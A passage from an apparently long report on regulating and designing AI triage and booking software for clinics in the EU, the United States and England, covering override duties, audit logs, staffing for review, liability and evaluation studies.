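A regulator could still find a service in breach if it reviews bookings too slowly, because oversight has to be effective and the measures have to match the system's risks and autonomy. If a system can book a patient with a possible heart attack for Thursday and nobody reads the booking until that day, it is hard to call the oversight effective. This argument seems strong, but no court can test it until the duties apply.

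The amended Article 4 already requires clinics to take measures to help their staff understand the AI they use, though it does not oblige them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Logs in the EU

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These records must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. Manufacturers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law requires otherwise. The July 2026 amendments did not change these provisions.

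Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a medical dispute. German doctors must keep patients' records for ten years. If a clinic deleted its logs after six months, the patient's record might still show a Thursday appointment but not that software had chosen it. The clinic could argue that it had met the legal minimum, but a period suited to the purpose of triage should surely be longer.

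The Act requires deployers to keep only the logs "under their control". If the supplier runs the system on its own servers, the clinic may hold few logs and will need a contract that gives it access. The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of biometric identification systems, so a triage log that records each recommendation could satisfy much of Article 12 even if it omits a nurse's reasons for changing one.

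### When decision support escapes regulation in the United States

American law starts from a different question, which is whether the software is a medical device at all. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained its reading of the exemption in guidance that it revised on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

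- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations" and not rely primarily on them.

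The last condition, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is the nearest American equivalent to a rule on override. The EU requires high-risk software to let clinicians check it, whereas in the United States, letting them check it can take the software out of device regulation. An American manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to show the software's reasoning and leave the decision to a clinician, at least formally. The condition concerns what the software is intended to allow, and the manufacturer does not have to prove that busy clinicians actually review the basis for its recommendations.

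Urgency makes the exemption harder to get. A clinician who must act immediately may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so the FDA treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that time-critical use can bring even otherwise low-risk software under FDA oversight. An emergency department program like TriageGO would probably not qualify for the exemption, however good its explanations. Software for general practice is harder to classify because the same form receives requests about verrucas and heart attacks, and their urgency is unknown until triage is done.

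Software that advises patients directly can't meet the third condition, since no health professional receives the recommendation. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, describes such software as generally a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that the agency's existing digital health policies apply to it.

One of those policies covers programs that use a questionnaire to ask users about their symptoms and then recommend a suitable type of healthcare facility. The FDA considers these programs low-risk and does not intend to enforce its device requirements against them, so a patient-facing triage tool can legally be a device and still reach patients without FDA review. It is much less certain that the policy also covers a program that rates urgency with machine learning and books the appointment.

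The FDA issued the 2026 guidance without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The guidance never specifically mentions AI. The new version is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, which could help some triage tools. The four conditions are in the statute, so the FDA can't remove them.

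Federal law imposes no general duty to log an AI system's recommendations and the changes staff make to them. Device manufacturers must keep complaint files and report deaths and serious injuries. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused, but doctors' offices are exempt. The HIPAA security rule requires clinics to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Because the rule is meant to protect that data, a log that shows who opened a file may not show what the software advised.

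### Safety standards and device rules in England

England has two clinical safety standards for health software, and both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to the NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements*. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or practice that uses the product. The main requirements of DCB0129 are a proportionate process for managing clinical risk, safety documents, and a clinical safety officer who stays involved throughout development, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

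DCB0160 requires a practice to consider how it will use the software, check that the manufacturer complies with DCB0129 and carry out its own clinical risk assessment. A practice should not adopt a product that does not meet the standards, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. Both standards apply whether or not the product contains AI, so they also cover an online form with fixed rules.

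The standards set no response time, but they can lead a practice to set its own. For example, a practice might list "urgent patient booked too late" as a hazard and, as the safeguard, have a nurse check all new bookings within 30 minutes. The safety case, the written argument that the system is acceptably safe, then depends on those checks. If nobody checks bookings after 6 p.m., the practice has to find another safeguard for the night, switch the system off or admit that the argument does not hold. I think this is the most useful feature of any of the rules here, although how well it works depends on an honest assessment and on someone outside the practice reading it.

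Both standards also require records, mainly a hazard log and the safety case. These describe the whole system, so evidence of what happened to one patient has to come from the patient's record and the software's logs. NHS England consulted on changes to the two standards until 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, and they remain mandatory during the review.

Software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment must also comply with the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. This will normally include software that rates symptoms by urgency. The regulations are based on older EU law and have let many manufacturers of standalone software certify their own products. They require manufacturers to control risks and, since June 2025, to monitor products in use more closely,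 but they contain no equivalent of Article 14.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

Data protection law gives patients in England a right to human intervention that the safety standards do not. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the rule on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect in February 2026. The articles apply to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and are taken without "meaningful human involvement".

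The new rules are looser for most personal data but stay strict for health data. Without the patient's explicit consent, a fully automated decision based on health data must be either legally authorised or necessary for a contract, and must also meet a test of substantial public interest. Practices normally handle health data on the basis that they are providing care, but that basis is not enough by itself to permit such a decision.

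The practice must also tell the patient about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards depend on the patient to act, but the woman who thinks she has indigestion is content with a Thursday appointment and has no reason to ask for a human. Even when a patient does ask, the general deadline for answering data protection requests is one month.

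A practice can avoid these rules by meaningfully involving a person in the decision. A nurse who reads each request and can change the result meets that standard. A receptionist who confirms 200 bookings with one click almost certainly doesn't. A nurse who checks the night's bookings in the morning falls somewhere in between. If the software has already sent patients final confirmations, it made the decision alone. If it marks the appointments as provisional until the nurse confirms them, the practice has a better case. Article 22 of the EU GDPR contains a similar restriction, which already applies, well before the AI Act's high-risk duties do.

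### One booking system under three regimes

Suppose a supplier sells the same system to private clinics in Germany and Ohio and to an NHS practice in Leeds. The system questions patients online, uses machine learning to rate their urgency and books appointments without prior review. At 11 p.m. it gives the woman with chest pressure an appointment on Thursday.

| | Germany | Ohio | Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
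| Likely status | Medical device, high-risk under the AI Act | Medical device, perhaps without active enforcement | Medical device, also covered by both safety standards |
| Ability to override | Required by Article 14 from August 2028; human intervention under the GDPR now | No general federal requirement | Human intervention under the UK GDPR; other safeguards from the practice's risk assessment |
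| Main records | AI Act logs for at least six months, from August 2028 | Complaints, serious incidents and access to patient data | Hazard log, safety case and patient record |
| Response time or staffing level | None | None | None |

In Germany, whether Article 14 ever applies could depend on when the system is first put on the market. If the supplier puts it on the market in 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the private clinic may keep using it after August 2028 without the new override and logging duties. All of those duties would apply to a version first put on the market in September 2028.

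The clinic in Ohio could ask the supplier for a version that sends a nurse a draft booking with the reasons for it. This would be safer if the nurse read the draft promptly. It might also bring the software closer to the decision support exemption from FDA oversight, unless the FDA regarded the triage as time-critical. The Cures Act also exempts software for administering appointment schedules, but that exemption would not cover this product, even if it were called scheduling software, because it also determines how long a patient with chest pressure can wait.

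The practice in Leeds has the clearest duty to consider overnight requests before it switches the system on. It would need a valid legal basis for automated decisions about health, and a risk assessment that sets out what happens to an urgent patient at 11 p.m. Yet it too could have correct documents and a working override button while the woman's request sat unread until 8 a.m.

### Whether the overseeing clinician should be liable

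If the woman has a heart attack on Wednesday, her family may sue, but none of these regimes makes the overseeing nurse automatically liable for the software's mistake. The AI Act puts its duties on manufacturers and deployers, and a negligence claim would depend on whether the nurse acted with reasonable care. In England the employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence, and a state-backed scheme has covered NHS claims against general practices since 2019. A professional regulator could still investigate the nurse.

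One argument for holding the clinician liable is that she may be the last person who can prevent the harm, and she has the training to see that a patient who feels chest pressure when climbing stairs should not wait three days. She would also have less reason to read before approving if approval carried no personal consequences. The physicians in Pakistan who followed planted errors had training and time, so they could probably have taken more care. Clinicians already answer for decisions they make with a telephone protocol or a laboratory result, and it would be odd if buying software reduced what a patient could expect of them.

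Patients also have a practical interest, because it is much easier to show that a nurse failed to act on an obvious warning than to prove that a machine-learning model is defective, which takes expert evidence and access to the supplier's files.

The main argument against making the clinician liable for every error she misses is that she often controls very little. Her employer decides how many bookings she has to check and whether anyone works at night. The supplier may control the urgency rules, as Rapid Health does. If she were liable, both could save money on safety while she carried the risk, and a clinic could name an "overseer" mainly to have someone to blame.

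Liability can also distort how nurses use overrides. Courts that treat a departure from the software as suspicious would discourage overrides, just as managers can. If courts treat nurses as negligent whenever they accept an error by the software, nurses will protect themselves by marking many patients urgent, and the truly urgent patients will wait longer.

Suppliers are becoming easier to sue in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so national negligence law still decides most claims against clinicians and clinics.

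The better arguments on both sides support placing liability on whoever had control. If a nurse opened the woman's request, saw that the pressure came on when she climbed stairs, had time to call and did not change the booking, it is fair to examine the nurse's judgement. If the request was one of 300 that nobody could have read that night, the clinic should answer for its staffing. If the software did not include a question about exertion, or did not use the answer, the supplier should bear much of the loss. A court can distinguish these cases only if there is a record of what the nurse saw and when.

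## Designing the workflow, the override and the audit record

Suppose the practice in Leeds, a large one that receives 400 online requests a day, now redesigns its booking system. The software may still question patients, rate their urgency and reserve appointments, but staff must be able to change a decision before it harms anyone.

In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) describe a layer of fixed checks between an AI agent and a hospital's records. They apply it to tasks such as finding a patient a place in a nursing home, but have not tested it in live care. Two of its rules suit triage well: a task stays open until the software has evidence of the result, and a stalled task goes to a named person.

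### Six steps and their failures

| Step | Normal operation | If the software fails | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Asks about emergency signs first. A danger sign tells the patient to call 999 and alerts the duty nurse. | The page shows the practice's phone number, and an alarm sounds at reception. | After five minutes the alert also goes to the duty GP. |
| Missing information | Marks each essential question as yes, no or unanswered, and asks again about the blanks. | A nurse gets the request with a warning that the check did not run. | After ten minutes without an answer from the patient, a nurse gets the unfinished request. |
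| Scoring | Two models rate the urgency separately. | A request without two valid ratings goes to a nurse. | No person acts at this step. |
| Routing | Holds a provisional appointment and tells the patient when to expect confirmation. | Staff book by hand and phone the patient. | If an urgent patient has not opened the message within 15 minutes, staff phone. |
| Human review | A nurse confirms or changes the decision, within ten minutes for a danger sign and 30 for other flagged requests. | Staff work from a backup list of open requests. | The request goes to the duty GP, and the appointment stays provisional. |
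| Follow-up | The request stays open until the patient has received care or declined it. | Reception checks the day's urgent patients by hand. | Staff phone twice, then try the emergency contact. After a danger sign, they ask the ambulance service to check on the patient. |

These deadlines are judgements, and a practice would have to adjust them. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) allows 60 minutes to contact a patient whose reading from a home device suggests an emergency, which is too long for someone who may be having a heart attack.

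Fixed rules suit the emergency check because staff can inspect them, but a list of phrases is not enough. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used such lists to find serious cases among messages from a medical website. Its lists include "chest pain" and "crushing chest pain", but nothing that matches the woman's "pressure". The software should therefore also ask every patient a few direct questions. A language model can look for danger signs in unusual wording, as long as it can only add alerts, not cancel them.

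NHS England suggests that practices use a notice to ask patients to phone or come in about urgent problems. The doctors' union, the BMA, wants online tools to prevent patients from submitting urgent requests by mistake. A notice does not help a woman who mistakes an emergency for indigestion. A tool that detected the emergency and blocked her request would discard what may be the practice's only warning. The tool would be safer if it accepted the request, alerted a nurse and told the woman to call 999.

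The missing-information check has to cover earlier requests too. HSSIB's *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, a 2024 report by England's patient safety investigator, describes a patient who reported a skin problem online and mentioned a history of skin cancer. A GP made a non-urgent referral. When the problem got worse, the patient sent a second request that left out the history. Administrative staff assumed the patient was already under follow-up and treated the request as routine. Two weeks later a GP suspected a more aggressive cancer. Software could have shown the two requests together and treated "getting worse" as a reason for clinician review. HSSIB also saw several requests that staff had pasted into the wrong patient's notes, so the software should match the patient's identity and then transfer each request automatically.

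The workflow should never treat an unusable rating as routine. In Zhou and Li's tests, up to 2.7% of a model's replies contained no valid urgency level, which would be 11 requests a day at this practice. They sent these cases to a person when they simulated human review, but they also instructed the models to recommend a routine visit if a message had no usable clinical content. A practice should not copy that default, because a nearly empty message may come from someone too ill to type more.

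ClinGuard "fails closed", meaning it authorises no action if it cannot check its rules or write to its log. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital's work then depends on the checking software staying available. In triage, failing closed is right for bookings but dangerous for patients' messages. If the log stops working, the software should stop confirming appointments but still pass every request to staff and show patients the phone number.

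Automatic checks of this kind also detect only certain kinds of fault. In bench tests, ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults that the researchers had planted in proposals for synthetic patients, and 87.4% of 500 in proposals based on real hospital records. The faults were formal ones, such as outdated patient data or a half-finished step reported as complete. A similar check could stop the software from confirming a booking while an essential answer was missing, but it would not flag pressure felt when climbing stairs as a bad sign.

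### What "instant" should mean

For the patient, the relevant time runs from a person's action to its effect on the patient's care, although a supplier may call an override instant because the screen changes at once. Wu and colleagues measured 0.13 milliseconds for their kill switch, which shuts down a whole type of task. A nurse who changes the woman's appointment at 8.30 a.m. may see the new entry almost as fast. But if the software texts the woman and she doesn't look at her phone until 12.30, the override has taken four hours. If the nurse phones and she answers, it takes a minute or two.

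Raising a patient to emergency level should therefore prompt a phone call, while a text is enough to move an appointment from Thursday to Wednesday. The practice should separately measure how long each request waits before a nurse opens it, because a fast override cannot make up for the time a request sits unread. The red alerts that reached Leicester's dashboard after hours, for example, sat unread.

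A nurse should be able to reverse a booking with one action. The software should then make the new arrangement, cancel the old appointment and send a correction, in that order, so that the patient isn't left without either booking. The correction has to identify the earlier text, with wording such as "Please ignore our message about Thursday." If the earlier text advised staying at home, a nurse should phone, because the patient may already be following that advice.

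### Who may override or stop the software

Any staff member, including a receptionist, should be able to raise a patient's urgency, but only a clinician trained in triage should be able to lower it. Patients also need a way to challenge the decision. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that either a patient or a clinician must be able to stop an AI system's output from taking effect until a person has reviewed it. It recommends that health institutions check for this before buying a system.

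Every screen and message should show a phone number and a button that requests a call. The person who answers should see what the patient has already typed. HSSIB met patients who wrongly believed they could no longer phone or visit their practice. Its investigators also watched a father ask for an urgent appointment for his son at 9.30 a.m. because the online form had closed. The receptionist had no appointments left and told him to call NHS 111, the national advice line. NHS England now requires practices to keep the form, the phones and the front door open throughout working hours, and does not accept 111 as a substitute during those hours.

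The practice needs separate controls for the automation and the form. Any clinician on duty should be able to turn off automatic rating and booking immediately, without asking permission, while the form continues to accept requests for staff to read. Turning the automation back on should require the clinical safety officer's agreement, after someone has found the fault. The software should also turn off automatic booking when no reviewer is logged in or an emergency alert goes unanswered. ClinGuard has a similar "circuit breaker" that reduces what the AI may do alone when warning signs appear.

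Closing the form is harder to justify. NHS England allows it during working hours only in exceptional circumstances and with the agreement of the local NHS body that commissions the practice. The BMA wants practices to be able to close it briefly when overwhelmed or short of staff, with phones and reception still open. Its concern is reasonable, because an unread request may describe an emergency, and accepting more requests than staff can read may give patients false reassurance. But closing the form moves patients to a phone queue, and some will give up. Practices could keep the form open more safely by adding emergency questions and a clear warning about the delay, but only if someone can still respond to the alerts those questions trigger.

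Turning off the automation also creates work. If a nurse turns it off at noon with 200 requests still to come, and each takes four minutes to read, staff have more than 13 hours of extra reading that afternoon. A practice that has planned for only a few hours of review may hesitate to use the stop button when it should. It needs to plan in advance how to cover the extra work, such as by cancelling routine clinics or borrowing nurses from a neighbouring practice.

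### Whether raising urgency should be easier than lowering it

The case for making upgrades easier than downgrades is that a missed emergency does more harm than a false alarm. In the earlier example of 200 emergencies, the service missed 17, including nine that staff wrongly downgraded. If an extra step before each downgrade cut those nine to three, the service would miss 11. The extra step also carries little risk for the patient concerned, who keeps the higher urgency until the nurse completes it.

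The case against it is that urgent appointments are limited. If staff needlessly moved 40 patients a day to ten-minute urgent appointments, this would use up 6.7 hours of clinicians' time, and patients with real emergencies might wait longer. Staff also need to downgrade some software's ratings often. When two models in the tests by Zhou and Li agreed that a message was urgent, they were right only about a quarter of the time, and the published counts imply that most of the wrong ratings were too high. If the software makes each downgrade difficult, nurses may stop correcting these ratings.

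The best compromise is to make the extra step before a downgrade depend on the original urgency level. A nurse should speak to the patient before downgrading an emergency, but should be able to change "urgent" to "routine" after reading the request. Requiring a second clinician's signature takes two people away from other patients, so it seems excessive unless the patient can't be reached.

### Whether each override needs a reason

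Written reasons for overrides help a practice fix its software, because they show whether a nurse had new information or disagreed with the threshold. Having to write a reason may also make someone reconsider a poor downgrade.

However, extra work can discourage corrections, as it did in the experiment with 2,784 people. When they are busy, staff may also write "clinical judgement" every time, which doesn't explain why they made the correction.

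The nurse should choose a reason from a short list before downgrading a request, but should make an upgrade immediately and choose the reason before the end of the shift. The list could have four entries: new information from the patient, information in the request that the software missed, a different view of the same facts, and something else. The software should also ask for a reason for one in 20 acceptances, chosen at random, so that agreeing is not always the quicker option.

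Alamoudi and colleagues suggest an "override required" prompt for high-risk borderline cases but don't explain how it would work. One version would show the patient's answers and the main danger signs without suggesting a triage level, so the nurse would have to choose one.

### What the audit record contains

The audit record must let someone reconstruct the decision without asking the people involved. ClinGuard's version stores the information the system had at the time, the rules it applied with their version numbers, the options it rejected, the people who signed off, and the action and its result. A triage record must also show what was on the nurse's screen and when the patient's care changed. Without the screen contents, nobody can tell whether the nurse overlooked a warning or never received one.

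The entries below are for the woman with chest pressure. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient | Identity matched by NHS number and date of birth |
| Request received | Monday, 08:15:40 |
| Patient's own words | "Pressure in my chest since yesterday, on the stairs. Probably indigestion." |
| Answers | Chest pain now: no. Breathless: no. Known heart disease: no. Spreads to arm or jaw: unanswered. |
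| Versions | Form 4.2; emergency rules 11; model A 3.1; model B 2.0; model instructions 7 |
| Emergency check | No danger sign found |
| Scores | Model A: routine. Model B: urgent. |
| Reason for review | Models disagreed; one essential answer missing |
| Software's action | 08:15:52: held an appointment for Thursday at 10:20 and texted that a nurse would check the request by 08:45 |
| What the nurse saw | 08:27:10: copy of the screen, with the patient's words at the top, the blank answer, both scores, and "no chest pain" as model A's main reason |
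| Override | 08:28:30: duty nurse, staff number 12, raised the level from routine to emergency |
| New information | By phone: pressure came back while sitting down and spread to the left arm |
| Effect on care | 08:31:00: nurse told the patient to sit still and wait for an ambulance |
| Further action | 08:31:40: nurse requested the ambulance. 08:33:00: software cancelled Thursday's appointment. |
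| Reason for override | 08:41:00: information in the request that the software missed |
| Arrival | 09:24:00: hospital confirmed that the patient had arrived |
| Outcome | Wednesday: hospital letter reported unstable angina, a sudden worsening of the heart's blood supply. Nurse closed the request. |

The override took two and a half minutes to affect the woman's care. She had already waited eleven and a half minutes for the nurse to open the request, so a faster override button would have saved her very little time.

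The record also shows why the emergency check failed. The question on the form was about chest pain "now", and she truthfully answered no because she had felt pressure rather than pain, and it had gone. The practice can change the question to cover pain, pressure or tightness in the past few days. Before using the new version, the practice should test it on the old requests, as Wu and colleagues recommend for rule changes, and look for emergencies that it newly catches or newly misses.

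The audit record needs to cover accepted recommendations and unopened requests as fully as it covers overrides. For unopened requests, it needs to include when each deadline passed and whom the software alerted, because a record of only people's actions would not show a missed deadline.

After a patient comes to harm, staff, the practice and the supplier may all have a reason to alter the record. ClinGuard makes changes visible with hashes, short codes computed from the contents of an entry. Each entry includes the code of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. An administrator with full access could still delete the latest entries or replace the whole log, so Wu and colleagues also want the newest code published regularly to an outside witness. They checked a chain of 100,000 entries in 0.66 seconds, so checking time is not much of an obstacle.

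### How many requests staff can review

Reading all 400 requests at four minutes each takes about 27 staff hours a day, the full-time work of nearly four nurses. If the software flags 15% of requests for review, staff read 60, which takes four hours.

The reading takes four hours, but meeting a 30-minute deadline requires a reviewer to be available whenever the form accepts requests. That is ten and a half hours on a normal working day, or 24 if the form stays open overnight. Requests also arrive in bursts. GPs have told Pulse they worry about a rush at 6.20 p.m., shortly before they close. If 20 requests arrived then, one nurse would need until 7.40 p.m. to read them all, but only 12 minutes to read the three that the software would flag on average.

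Under the 2026/27 contract, English practices have until the end of the next working day to respond to non-urgent requests but must deal with urgent ones the same day, according to Pulse's *GP contract to mandate same-day access for ‘clinically urgent’ patients*. A person or a system therefore has to sort all 20 requests before the nurse goes home.

Having nurses read only the flagged requests takes less staff time but leaves 340 of the 400 daily requests unread. Suppose eight of the 400 are urgent and the software flags seven of them. Each day, one urgent patient would be missed without a nurse having a chance to notice. If staff also read a random 5% of the unflagged requests, they would spend a little over an hour a day and find such a patient about once every 20 days. The override records would look reassuring because they would not include the other missed patients. Each decision on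 an unread request would also be fully automated and subject to the legal conditions for such decisions.

Which requests the software flags for review matters as much as how many it flags. If it flags only those it rates as urgent, reviewers can correct overtriage but cannot catch emergencies it has wrongly rated as routine. Any emergency the reviewers wrongly downgrade adds to the number missed. The software must therefore also flag some low-rated requests, such as those with missing answers, a second message about the same problem or conflicting ratings from two models.

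Reading everything also has risks. GPs told HSSIB that working through many online requests caused "decision fatigue" and could lead them to miss something. Staff could instead read the flagged 15% in full and spend 30 seconds on the patient's own words in each of the others, which would take just under seven hours in total. A nurse would probably notice "pressure in my chest". But nobody appears to have tested how many emergencies staff would catch this way, and they may be reading less carefully by the 300th message of the day.

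### Sending disagreements to a person

In May 2026, Zhou and Li tested disagreement between models as a flag for human review. Pairs of models sorted 300 patients' messages into four levels: self-care, a routine visit, urgent review within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. If both models chose the same level, the simulated service accepted it; otherwise, the message went to a person. Across five pairings, the models disagreed on 32% to 43% of messages. At those rates, staff at the Leeds practice would spend 8.5 to 11.4 hours a day reading 128 to 171 requests.

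Agreement was a good sign only for the least urgent messages:

| Level both models chose | How often it was right |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91% to 98% |
| Routine visit | 54% to 63% |
| Urgent review | 24% to 27% |
| Emergency | 45% to 56% |

Zhou and Li therefore suggest that a future service might accept agreement on self-care, with audits, but should keep a person involved in urgent and emergency decisions. If the Leeds practice sent everything except agreed self-care to a nurse, it would save much less time than expected from the disagreement rate. The pairing that agreed on self-care most often did so for 75 of the 300 messages, so the practice's staff would still spend 20 hours a day reading 300 requests. About nine patients a day would wrongly get self-care advice. With the most accurate pairing, that number would fall to one or two, but staff would read for 22.5 hours a day.

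These figures may not hold in a real practice. The researchers deliberately included more messages with emergency keywords, and the two people who settled the correct levels were not described as clinicians. The models were small or inexpensive, and stronger models might agree correctly more often, although two models can still make the same mistake. None of the four leading models rated any of the 26 emergencies as self-care or a routine visit, but with so few cases, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 11%.

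The simulation also assumed that the person who reviewed a disagreement was always right, which Kim and colleagues show is optimistic. Six clinicians rated readings from patients' home devices on a four-level scale. Any two clinicians chose the same level for only 59.7% of readings, and when clinicians rated a reading again, they matched their earlier choice 75.8% of the time. When two clinicians agreed that a reading was an emergency, a third recognised it in 60% of cases. The researchers work for the company that developed the study's AI system, which did better on that measure, but their affiliation doesn't explain why the clinicians disagreed with one another.

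Those clinicians had only records to work from, while a nurse who is unsure about a request can phone the patient. The practice has to allow time for these calls. If a third of the 60 flagged requests need a six-minute call, review time rises from four hours to six.

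## Measuring whether the whole workflow is safe

The Leeds practice has a workflow on paper, but nobody knows whether it would get urgent patients care sooner. No single test can establish this, because the result depends on both the software's judgement and how patients and staff respond to it. The practice should test in stages and let the software affect patients only as far as earlier results justify.

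| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Which known emergencies the software rates too low | Whether it would have obtained the same facts from a patient |
| Simulated patients | Whether it asks the right questions and gives consistent answers | How real people describe their symptoms |
| Real users | Whether people understand the questions and the advice | How often it mishandles rare emergencies |
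| Silent mode | How it rates the practice's own patients | How staff respond to its ratings |
| Supervised pilot | Which ratings staff change, and how quickly | Rare harms, and what happens once supervision ends |
| Randomised comparison | Whether the new arrangement causes better or worse care | The effect of later changes to software or staffing |
| Monitoring after launch | Faults that appear over time | What would have happened without the system |

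### What to count

The practice should choose its measures before it sees any results. A panel of clinicians from outside the practice would judge how urgent each checked request was, without seeing the software's rating or the nurse's decision.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Harm | Death, emergency admission or lasting injury within 30 days to which, in the panel's view, delay or wrong advice contributed |
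| Time to appropriate care | Time from the patient's first message to the first care that matches the panel's urgency level |
| Correct override | A change that brings the patient's level closer to the panel's |
| Incorrect override | A change that takes it further away |
| Response time | Time from a request's arrival until a nurse opens it, and from an override until it affects care |
| Workload | Staff minutes per 100 requests, including phone calls, technical help and repeat contacts |

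These times can differ a lot for one patient. The override reached the woman with chest pressure about 15 minutes after she wrote, but she arrived at the hospital after 68 minutes. Her appropriate care probably began when the ambulance crew reached her. The practice's audit record doesn't contain that time, so the practice would have to get it from the ambulance service.

An average can hide the worst delays, as the daytime median in Leicester did, so the practice should also report the share of emergencies that got appropriate care within a set time. It should count unopened requests as failures.

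The panel should judge urgency from what was knowable at the time, before learning what happened to the patient. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, explain why outcomes alone make a poor reference standard. If staff rightly rate a patient as urgent and treat her in time, she may avoid intensive care, and her high rating would then look like an error.

### Past cases

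Heerschap and colleagues developed SAFE-Triage, a framework that combines simulated patients, automatic measures, and ratings by people and a language model. They used it to compare two triage tools for patients. One prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to choose an Emergency Severity Index level, and the other was a version with added rules. The largest test compared each tool's level with the one a triage nurse had recorded for 10,030 past emergency visits.

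| Nurse's level | Cases | Undertriaged by prompted model | Undertriaged by version with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,185 | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 4,872 | 10.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 3,930 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 4 or 5 | 43 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 10,030 | 13.1% | 29.8% |

The prompted model's overall rate was 13.1%, but it failed to recognise two-thirds of the most urgent patients. Nearly all of those errors were by one level, and it placed only 1.9% of level 1 patients at level 3 or lower, compared with 45.1% for the other version. How much a one-level error matters depends on where the patient is. A patient at home should probably go to an emergency department whether they are level 1 or level 2, but one who has already arrived and can't breathe needs treatment at once. For a tool that patients use at home, the roughly 500 level 2 patients whom the model placed at level 3 may be the greater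 worry.

The nurses had measured vital signs and seen the patients, while the tools had only text, so some of the disagreements may reflect missing information instead of poor judgement. However, the tools would also lack this information when used by a patient typing at home.

The results also don't show that adding rules to a language model makes it less safe. In the second version, a statistical model chose the level, and it treated any symptom missing from the notes as absent. The researchers had fitted this model to the same 10,030 cases they tested it on, so even its poor accuracy is probably an overestimate. When they held back a fifth of the cases for testing, its accuracy was 39.6%, compared with 42.8% in the main analysis.

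One of the smaller tests shows why a practice should check that patients' answers affect the rating. A man in his sixties had back pain, leg weakness and loss of bowel control, which together suggest pressure on the spinal nerves. The second version asked about such symptoms in all 20 runs, but the simulated patient never confirmed them. Confirming them would not have changed the rating, because the tool calculated it from the case data, not the conversation. The tool put him at level 3, although the nurse had put him at level 1.

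Every patient in the large test went on to be admitted to hospital, and both tools overtriaged all 43 patients at levels 4 and 5. The test therefore provides no evidence on whether patients could safely follow either tool's advice to stay at home, which matters a great deal to a general practice.

Past mistakes make useful test cases too. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) turned reports of serious errors in Swedish telephone triage into 69 written cases. Seven physicians played each patient and entered the symptoms into a rule-based checker. The checker chose the right urgency in 91% of the 390 attempts that the researchers kept, and the right or a higher urgency in 94%.

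All 25 undertriaged attempts came from four cases. Two of these exposed gaps in the checker's questions, which its developers could then fix. Seven physicians entering the same case don't count as seven independent patients, so the results should also be counted by case. On that count, the checker failed on four of 64, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 15%. The 64 cases were ones that people had got wrong, and software may struggle with different ones. Some of the researchers worked for Platform24, a digital health company.

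Overall accuracy depends on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), six models averaged 89.1% accuracy on 50 cases, half of which needed immediate emergency care. The models were better at recognising these emergencies than at separating routine appointments from care at home. A model that is right for 98% of emergencies and 80% of other patients would be 89% accurate on a test with equal numbers of each, but only about 80% accurate in a practice where one request in 50 is an emergency.

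### Why a high AUC does not settle the matter

Developers often summarise a risk score's performance by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

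In their October 2026 meta-analysis, Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies of AI models that predicted critical care or deterioration among adults in emergency departments. The pooled AUC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). In the same studies, the AUC for conventional triage was 0.065 to 0.120 lower. In a new setting, the AI models' AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. The four studies were published between 2018 and 2021, before today's language models.

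A hospital can't use a model without choosing a threshold, and the AUC does not show how many patients the model will miss there. For a tool that answers only "urgent" or "not urgent", the AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Two very different tools can therefore have the same AUC. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 visitors need critical care:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.0% | 80.0% |
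| Specificity | 79.8% | 94.8% |
| AUC | 0.874 | 0.874 |
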